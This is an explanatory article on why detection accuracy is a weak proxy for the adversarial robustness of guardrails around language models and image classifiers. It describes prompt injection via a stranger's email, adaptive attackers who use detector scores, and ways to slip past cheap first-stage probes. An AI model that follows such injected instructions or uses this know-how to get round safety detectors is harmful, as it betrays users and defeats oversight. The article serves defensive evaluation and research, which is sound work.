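# Detection accuracy as a proxy for adversarial robustness, and how defences should be tested against adaptive attackers

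## Detectors, attackers and how each is scored

In machine learning security, a detector (also called a filter or guardrail) is a model or rule that labels an input or an output as an attack or as acceptable. Developers place detectors around image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents, and they mostly judge a detector by its detection accuracy, which they measure by running it on a collection of known attacks and counting how many it catches. The people who depend on the detector usually want to know its adversarial robustness, which is how well the defence will hold against someone who sets out to beat it. Researchers have argued since at least 2017 about how well detection accuracy predicts adversarial robustness.

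### What the attacks look like

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case". In the standard illustration, adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda changes the classifier's answer to "gibbon", though the photograph looks the same to a person. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the pattern is so faint that a standard 8-bit image file could not store it.

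*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks of language models from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request, such as one for help with a weapon, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and an email from a stranger contains an instruction to send private files elsewhere. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, and may follow the stranger's instruction.

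### Where a detector sits

A detector usually sits in front of the model. In the arrangement described in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, the detector receives each input first and either blocks it or forwards it unchanged. It has no memory of earlier inputs and no access to what the model does next.

A detector can also check the model's answer. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model produces it. Checking the answer as well may add little. On one open model, the detector in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) caught 93.1% of jailbreaks from the prompt alone and 93.9% from the prompt and answer together. Separate classifiers can also miss jailbreaks, because an answer can look harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei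 and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces Anthropic's pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt.

Their later system also has a detector inside the model. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing each word. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe needs almost no extra compute. It screens all traffic and passes only the exchanges it flags as suspicious to a more compute-intensive check.

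### Thresholds and the two error rates

Most detectors work in two steps. They compute a score for the input, then compare it with a threshold, a number that the developer fixes in advance. At or above the threshold the detector flags the input; below it, the input passes. Take a detector with scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.5, and send it 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests. With invented numbers, the result might be this:

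| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged and blocked | 900 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 100 | 99,000 |
| Passed, and the model did what the attacker wanted | 40 | n/a |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result despite the defence, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.

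Describing a detector requires both error rates, because a single percentage of correct labels can be nearly meaningless when attacks are rare. This detector labels 98.9% of all inputs correctly, but a rule that never flags anything would label 99.0% correctly. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than half of the 1,900 blocked requests are harmless.

If the threshold is lowered to 0.2, the same detector might flag 970 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests, and if it is raised to 0.8, 700 attacks and only 100 harmless requests. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes an extreme case in which two early detectors of altered images could reach a 70% detection rate on small colour photographs only by flagging 40% of the unaltered ones.

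To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points above with straight lines, and extending the curve to (0, 0) and (1, 1), gives an AUROC of about 0.98. Roughly 95% of that area comes from false positive rates above 5%, where hardly any operator would run a detector. Some developers plot the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale for this reason.

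Operators have to pick one point on the curve, and they generally start from the false positive rate they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of real chatbot use. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three published prompt-injection detectors to allow 1% false positives on a set of ordinary prompts, then tested the detectors on other material at the same thresholds. Protect AI's detector missed 55% of the attacks in the original set, and its false positive rate on harmless emails and tables was 40%. Biswas also used a general-purpose language model as a detector. On one class of hidden instructions it had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks, because its scores separated attacks from harmless documents fairly well but the threshold was poorly placed.

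A better threshold does not always exist. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tried every threshold on harmless prompts about security topics, which superficially resemble attacks. They wanted a false positive rate of at most 10% and an F1 of at least 0.95, where F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. No threshold met both targets, and the best detector still flagged about 23% of the harmless prompts.

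### A missed attack is not yet a successful one

To succeed, an attack on a guarded model must pass the detector and then make the model do what the attacker wants. The miss rate measures only the first step. In the table, the miss rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 4%, because 40 of the 100 attacks that passed the detector also succeeded against the model.

Biswas measured both on real detectors. Prompt-Guard-2, a small detector from Meta, missed 117 of 210 injections hidden in documents, or 56%. Against an open model with seven billion parameters, about 25% of the 210 injections both passed the detector and worked, compared with 41% that worked when there was no detector. The detector therefore reduced the attacker's success, though by less than its catch rate might suggest. It showed no sign of picking out the dangerous injections. Of those it missed, 44% worked on the model, compared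 with 37% of those it caught, a difference within the margin of error.

Other detectors do perform differently on injections that the model follows and injections that it ignores, but some are better at detecting the ones it ignores. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five detection methods that use a model's internals, and scored each separately on the two kinds of injection. On one of the two models tested, PIShield and Attention Tracker had nearly the same overall AUROC, 0.793 and 0.794, but on the injections that the model followed, PIShield scored 0.637 and Attention Tracker 0.949. The likely reason is that PIShield learns to recognise that an injection is present, while Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's task, which is closer to the harm itself.

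The best threshold can depend on whether a developer counts the jailbreaks that the detector misses or only those that succeed. *SelfGrader* (2026) defines the defender's aim as minimising the probability that a jailbreak succeeds plus the probability that the detector flags a harmless request. Suppose that the model complies with 40% of the jailbreaks that pass the detector. The sum is then 6.2% at a threshold of 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 12.1% at 0.8, so 0.5 is best. If the miss rate replaces the success rate, the sums become 8%, 11% and 30.1%, and the best threshold is 0.2, the strictest, which blocks 5,000 harmless requests.

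The attack success rate also has problems, starting with how to define success. Disguising a request to get it past a detector can make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, one method of disguise lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. They therefore counted a jailbreak's answer as harmful only if it scored at least half as high as an answer from the model without safeguards.

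*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge, often another language model, that decides whether each attack worked. In the paper's example, two systems each give way to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The number of tries matters even more. An attack with a 1% chance of working once has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The paper takes the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, while its rival scored 31% using a single response.

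### Threat models and what the attacker knows

An attack success rate therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they may change and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence. NIST, the US standards institute, uses much the same headings in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks.

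In the panda example, the attacker might want any wrong label or a particular one, and usually can't change any pixel by more than a small fixed amount. In other fields, a limit on the size of the change makes little sense. A malware author can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

Threat models for the same kind of detector can differ greatly. The attacker in Shire and Kim's benchmark draws from a fixed set of injections and gets no feedback. The attacker in Nasr and colleagues' automated attack receives the detector's score after each attempt and is assumed to have a large computing budget. Both groups tested a detector from Protect AI, but under such different conditions that their results aren't directly comparable.

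For detectors, the most important part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, used three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks the model alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector the same way, find an attack that defeats it, and hope the attack also works on the real one. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters, and can tune an attack against the detector and model together. Attackers at the last two levels can design an attack for the particular defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

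Each level includes the abilities of the one below, so a detector that fails against the unaware attacker fails against all three. Passing that test proves much less, and Carlini and colleagues call the test an "absolute bare-minimum". They say that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this explicit when they used it. By default, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a secret, like a password, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

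### Average case and worst case

Detection accuracy is an average over a test set. In its simplest form, at a stated false positive rate:

*detection accuracy = test attacks flagged ÷ all test attacks*

Robustness is a worst case over everything that the threat model allows. Let success(*a*, *g*) be 1 if attack *a* passes the detector and makes the model do *g*, and 0 if not. Then:

*robustness = 1 − average over goals g of [ maximum over allowed attacks a of success(a, g) ]*

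In words, it is the share of the attacker's goals that no permitted attack can reach. Carlini and colleagues give the same definition for images, with the size of the classifier's error in place of success. The second formula averages only over goals. For each goal the attacker chooses the attack, so the defence fails on that goal if any one attack works, however many others it blocks.

The two quantities also have to be measured differently. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate the average, but finding the worst case requires searching all permitted attacks, and there are nearly always too many to check. Random testing doesn't help much, because failures can be very rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore attack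 the defence as hard as they can and report the best attack they found. The result is an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack could only lower the figure.

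## What detection accuracy measures and why developers rely on it

Attacking a detector as hard as possible takes skilled people, money and time, and the work has to be repeated whenever the detector changes. A fixed test avoids most of that work. Once someone has collected and labelled the attacks, a developer can run any number of detectors on them, get repeatable results and compare designs on identical inputs.

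Anthropic's bug-bounty programme for *Constitutional Classifiers* gives an idea of how much time and money it takes to test a defence with human attackers instead. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to make a guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

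The red-teamers tested a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for real use. Anthropic then built classifiers with many fewer false alarms and scored them on a random 10% of the prompts from the red-teaming programme. The new classifiers did better than the prototype, but Anthropic warned that the result might not be representative, because the red-teamers had not targeted the new version.

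Fixed tests also let developers try far more designs than any red team could attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs and needs a numerical score for every candidate. The probe they selected detected requests for help with cyberattacks almost as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted error of 2.64% against 2.04%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes. However, the researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

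A developer can test on a fixed dataset first and red-team afterwards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this for a system that Anthropic later deployed. They compared probe designs on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges, then put the finished system through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming.

### Anthropic's study of cheap jailbreak detectors

Running a second language model as a detector adds a lot of computation, about 25% per request when Claude 3.5 Haiku filters the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector could avoid most of this by reusing what the guarded model already computes. The study covered only prompts, which make up the vast majority of the text that such a system processes.

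The cheapest designs were linear probes. A linear probe multiplies the model's activations for a token (a word or part of a word) by learned weights and adds them up, and a high total means that the prompt looks harmful. The researchers tried three ways of getting from many tokens to one score:

- The mean probe averages over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average probe scores each token separately and keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half. Its final score is the highest value that this average reaches.
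- The suffix probe adds a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the model's activations at the last token.

The difference between the plain average and the moving average matters for long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.01, which looks harmless. The moving average reaches 0.5 after the first harmful token, 0.75 after the second and 0.999 after the tenth.

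A design that uses more compute retrains a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier. The original layer stays in place, so the model's ordinary answers don't change, and the detector reuses all the earlier computation. For comparison, the researchers trained dedicated detectors from the full-size model and from four smaller models in the same family, which use 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

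The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts from a set of written rules, and the researchers then varied the prompts, for example by translating them.

The test attacks came from two sources. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions that the researchers had altered, some in ways used in training and some in new ways. Another 2,500 were prompts from the *Constitutional Classifiers* red-teaming that an output classifier judged to have drawn a harmful answer. This made the test harder than one that holds back part of the training data, since a detector had to handle unfamiliar alterations and prompts written by people. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, which contains many requests that sound dangerous but aren't, so the researchers expected more false alarms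 than on ordinary traffic.

### False alarms at ten million requests a day

A detector on a popular service has to keep false alarms very rare. Suppose that a service receives ten million requests a day, that 1,000 of them are attacks, and that its detector catches 900 of these whatever the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are attacks |
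|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 47% |

At 10 million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day, or eleven for every attack caught. If the service blocks flagged requests automatically, 10,000 legitimate requests fail. If people check each flag, at a minute each, the false alarms alone take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time reviewers. Anthropic's improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which at this volume would be 38,000 more refusals a day.

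The problem is worse with agents, because a detector may check every email, web page or database record an agent reads during a task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. A prompt-injection detector from Protect AI flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had changed.

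Developers weigh false alarms against missed attacks when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. For harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, they gave a false alarm less than half the weight of a miss.

### Why ordinary AUROC misleads, and the log-scaled version

Nearly all of the area under an ordinary ROC curve comes from false positive rates too high for such a service. A detector that caught no attacks at false positive rates below 1%, but every attack from 1% upwards, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

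Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC but catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for a small open detector, reports that the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 on English jailbreaks but caught only 21.2% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The second version had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.5%.

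A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same data to detect prompt injections. One based on Microsoft's DeBERTa had a slightly higher AUROC than one based on Google's FLAN-T5 (0.976 against 0.971), but at 1% false positives it caught 43% of the attacks, while the FLAN-T5 detector caught 71%. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a language model acting as judge had the best AUROC on a mixture of injection benchmarks, but no detector, including the judge, caught more than 12.5% of the attacks at 1% false positives.

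Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a log-scaled AUROC. They plotted the true positive rate against the logarithm of the false positive rate and measured the area between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. If TPR(*x*) is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of *x*, and the area is rescaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, then:

*log-scaled AUROC = ½ × ∫ TPR(10^u) du, with u running from −3 to −1*

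On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. Two invented detectors show the effect:

| | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% | Ordinary AUROC | Log-scaled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5% | 20% | 90% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Detector B | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Ordinary AUROC favours A, although B catches twelve times as many attacks at 0.1%.

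It would be simpler to report the true positive rate at one low false positive rate, as both Liu and Jacob et al. do. Cunningham, Peng et al. considered a measurement at a single rate too noisy. With 5,000 harmless test prompts, for example, a false positive rate of 0.1% means five false alarms, so a handful of unusual prompts would determine the threshold.

Half of the log-scaled score comes from false positive rates between 1% and 10%, which are too high for most services. Including this range is more reasonable for this study than it would be for ordinary traffic, because so many of the study's harmless prompts resemble attacks. An operator who needs a particular false positive rate still has to look at the curve.

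### Results against cost

The retrained layer performed about as well as a dedicated detector with a quarter of the guarded model's cost:

| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Log-scaled AUROC compared with dedicated models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the models that cost 2% and 9% |
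| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the models that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the model that costs 25% |

The compute figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the size and structure of its models secret. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

The study also shows that the choice of fixed test can change which design looks best. On held-back data similar to the training prompts, the partly retrained models had much higher loss (a measure of error) than fully trained models that did equally well on the main test. Their loss was closer to that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the main test. A developer who had looked only at the held-back data would have rejected the design that proved the best value. The researchers' explanation is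 that a detector built on a larger model copes better with unfamiliar attacks.

They also tried a two-stage arrangement like that of Anthropic's later system, with a cheap detector in front of the full-size model. The cost is:

*total cost = cost of first stage + (share of harmless prompts passed on × cost of second stage)*

Running the moving-average probe on every prompt takes 0.1% of the compute needed to run the full-size detector on every prompt. If the probe sends 5% of harmless prompts to the detector, the total is 5.1%. The retrained layer takes 4.25% by itself, so using it as the first stage instead brings the total to 9.25%. The best combinations cut compute more than tenfold without significantly lowering the score. The probe was the better first stage on budgets below 5%. With a 5% budget, the retrained layer could send only 0.75% of harmless prompts to the detector, while the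 probe could send 4.9%.

Some combinations even scored slightly higher than the full-size model alone. The researchers think this happened because the two detectors made different mistakes. A prompt counted as harmful only if both flagged it, so the first stage could clear harmless prompts that the full-size model would have wrongly flagged. As long as the first stage let few attacks through, avoiding these false alarms raised the score more than the missed attacks lowered it.

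An attacker can exploit the same rule by finding a prompt that the lightweight first stage scores as safe, because the full-size model then never checks it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that the gain on fixed data may therefore not carry over to robustness, and that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage.

The researchers' main caveat applies to every detector in the study. The detectors used Claude 3 models, but the red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing of the detectors. Attacks collected against one system can bias a comparison with another. Probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating. The researchers recommend adaptive red-teaming before anyone takes the scores at face value or deploys the detectors. The study supports the narrower conclusion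 that one retrained layer and the moving-average probe are worth attacking next, and that the mean probe probably isn't, which is still useful to a developer with a limited red-teaming budget.

### What 60 catches out of 60 can support

Many evaluations of detectors are much smaller. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a fast detector that runs on the operator's own hardware. It converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts in the main test.

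Ahmed and colleagues then tested the detector on three families of known attacks. It caught all 60 prompts from an attack called GCG and all 100 prompts that hid a request by encoding it, but none of the 60 prompts from an attack called DrAttack. When they lowered the threshold to 0.03, the detector caught all 60 DrAttack prompts, with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The detector decodes encoded prompts in a preprocessing step, and without that step its catch rate on them fell from 100% to 7%. The threshold of 0.03 came from a search that included the DrAttack prompts, and it leaves almost no margin. The detector caught 75% of those prompts at a threshold of 0.04, 58% at 0.05, and none at 0.07.

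Some of the figures also conflict. The paper puts most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. It also reports that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, yet about 5% of the detector's flags in the main test were false alarms at the much higher threshold of 0.25. These last two results can't both be true if they describe the same 2,000 harmless prompts.

Even if the counts are right, 60 catches out of 60 do not show that the detector never misses. Suppose that it misses a fraction *p* of all GCG prompts of this kind. The probability that it catches 60 in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. To find the largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

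*(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%*

The result is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. At 4.9%, someone who drew GCG prompts at random would have an even chance of getting at least one past the detector within 14 tries. When a detector misses nothing in a test, the highest miss rate consistent with the result is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks. Catching 100 out of 100 attacks is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%, and showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 catches in a row.

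The same calculation applies to false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.15%, or up to 15,000 false alarms a day on the service with ten million requests.

The bound also assumes that the 60 prompts are independent draws from one source, and that future attacks will come from the same source. If the prompts are close variants, they provide much less evidence than 60 separate attacks would. A bound for GCG prompts does not apply to other attacks. At the same threshold, the detector missed none of the 60 GCG prompts but all 60 DrAttack prompts. Ahmed and colleagues did not test attackers who know the detector, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

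### The same detectors on different tests

A much larger comparison shows the same dependence on where the attacks come from. Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, supply the kind of text that an agent receives from its tools. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold to give 1% false positives and measured the share of attacks caught. Four of the fifteen show how far the results diverged:

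| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks.

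Liu argues that detectors work on inputs with the same form as their training data. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than those missing from its training set (52.1% against 55.8%). Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on agent-style inputs, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks.

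False positive rates were more consistent. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo mostly did so on τ-bench as well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. Results on ordinary text did not predict these rates well. The Protect AI detector that flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs flagged only 0.5% of web pages. An operator can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms from a fixed test that uses the operator's own kind of traffic. Liu treats even the best attack detection rates as upper bounds on what the detectors would catch from an adaptive attacker.

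## The argument from detection accuracy to robustness

A developer who ranks detectors by accuracy, and expects the winner to stand up best to attackers, relies on an argument with four steps:

1. A more accurate detector leaves fewer errors.
2. Fewer errors are harder for an attacker to find.
3. Future attacks will resemble the attacks in the test.
4. So the more accurate detector is also the more robust one.

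The claim is only that the more accurate of two detectors is harder to beat, which is all a developer choosing between them needs to know. It also has some common sense behind it, since few people would expect a detector that misses half of all known attacks to be harder to beat than one that misses one in a thousand.

### A more accurate detector leaves fewer errors

On the test set this is true by definition, but errors outside the test can multiply while the test score improves.

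Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this on a toy problem simple enough to check exactly. The classifier receives a point in 500-dimensional space and has to tell whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. For one type of network, 500 numbers determine the boundary between the two answers, and the network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if each number lies between about 0.59 and 1.

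The researchers started this network from a perfect setting, with all 500 numbers in range, and then trained it further in the ordinary way. Its average loss on test data kept falling, so by that measure the classifier was improving. But its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 training steps the researchers could find errors again.

### Fewer errors are harder to find

Suppose that a detector misses a fraction *m* of attacks and that each attempt is an independent draw. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

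*1 − (1 − m)^n*

With 99% detection, *m* is 0.01, and 100 tries give the attacker a 63% chance. With 99.9% detection, the attacker needs 1,000 tries for the same chance:

| Detection rate | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 63% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 70 | about 100 | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 700 | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 7,000 | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

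Under these assumptions, halving the error rate doubles the average number of tries an attacker needs to find an error. How much that helps depends on how easily the attacker can make more tries. The difference between 100 tries and 1,000 matters to someone typing prompts by hand, but may not matter to someone running a script unless the operator limits requests or bans accounts.

Most detectors fit the independence assumption poorly, though. They normally give the same answer to the same input, so an attack that gets through once will get through again for anyone who sends it. Their errors also cluster by attack type, as they did for Ahmed and colleagues' detector with GCG and DrAttack prompts.

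Two hypothetical detectors show how much this matters. Detector A misses a random 1% of attempts. Detector B always misses one kind of attack, which makes up 0.1% of what an attacker might try, and catches everything else. On a test drawn from the same range of attacks, A scores about 99% and B about 99.9%. If an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against each detector and reuses whatever works, about 100 get past A. Against B, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average to find the gap, and every later attempt succeeds, so about 9,000 get through. If the attacker publishes the discovery, others can skip the search.

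Systematic errors also help the defender, because a detector that has caught an attack will probably catch close variants of it. An attacker who keeps rewording one failed idea therefore gains less from 1,000 tries than the formula implies.

### Searching instead of guessing

The formula also assumes that attackers guess. An attacker who can see the model or its scores can search instead, using each result to choose the next input.

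Gilmer and colleagues trained a different network on the two spheres with 50 million examples. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then moved random points, step by step, in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After every step they put the point back on its sphere, so that it stayed a legitimate input with the same correct answer. This search found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

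So errors can be too rare for 20 million guesses to hit, yet a search can find them within 1,000 steps. The number of dimensions matters. When the researchers repeated the experiment in ten other settings, the search found no errors in those with fewer than 100 dimensions, but even a small colour photograph has thousands.

### How far away the nearest error can be

The best theoretical support for the argument comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation *s*. Take a clean image that a model labels correctly, make many noisy copies, and let *p* be the share of copies that the model gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as in a linear model, these two numbers determine the distance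 from the clean image to the nearest error:

*distance = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)*

Φ⁻¹(*p*), the inverse normal function, gives the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. It is negative when *p* is below one half.

The formula follows from considering only the direction towards the boundary. Say the boundary is a distance *d* away. A noisy copy crosses it only if the part of the noise in that direction is larger than *d*. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, so the probability of crossing is Φ(−*d*/*s*). Setting this equal to *p* and solving for *d* gives the formula. Noise in the other directions makes the picture look worse but doesn't bring it closer to the boundary.

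With *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, have 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the original. An attacker who knows the right direction needs less than a twentieth of that change to cause an error.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the formula still limits how far errors can be from their typical noisy image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given *p*, a flat boundary keeps errors as far from that image as any shape can. So for any model, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within −*s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*). This guarantee doesn't extend to the clean image they came from, so Ford and colleagues had to rely on experiments there. On several networks, the nearest error they could find was about as far from most clean images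 as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

A lower error rate in noise allows the nearest error to lie farther away, and in the experiments it generally did. This supports the step from fewer errors to harder attacks. Training on noisy images lowered the error rate in noise and, on average, moved errors farther away. So did adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against the model while it learns and train it on them.

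However, the distance grows very slowly:

| Error rate in noise | Limit on the distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28*s* |
| 1% | 2.33*s* |
| 0.1% | 3.09*s* |
| 0.01% | 3.72*s* |
| 0.0001% | 4.75*s* |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes a guessing attacker work ten times as long, but it raises the limit by only a third. Doubling the limit from 2.33*s* would require cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000, to fewer than two errors in a million.

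The result also concerns the error rate in noise around an image, which may be far higher than the error rate on an ordinary test. An ordinary network labelled 95% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while a network trained specifically on noisy images labelled only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly. The theorem is about Gaussian noise on continuous values, so it gives no number for a filter that reads prompts.

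### A task in which accuracy costs robustness

Raising ordinary test accuracy can reduce robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where this provably happens. The classifier must guess a hidden label, +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a noisy number that leans very slightly towards the label.

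Suppose a classifier can use 10,000 weak clues, each with a lean of 0.03 towards the correct label and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each clue is almost useless alone, but averaging them shrinks the noise to 0.01 and leaves the lean at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues.

An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.06 can turn each lean from +0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't turn the strong clue from +1 into −1.

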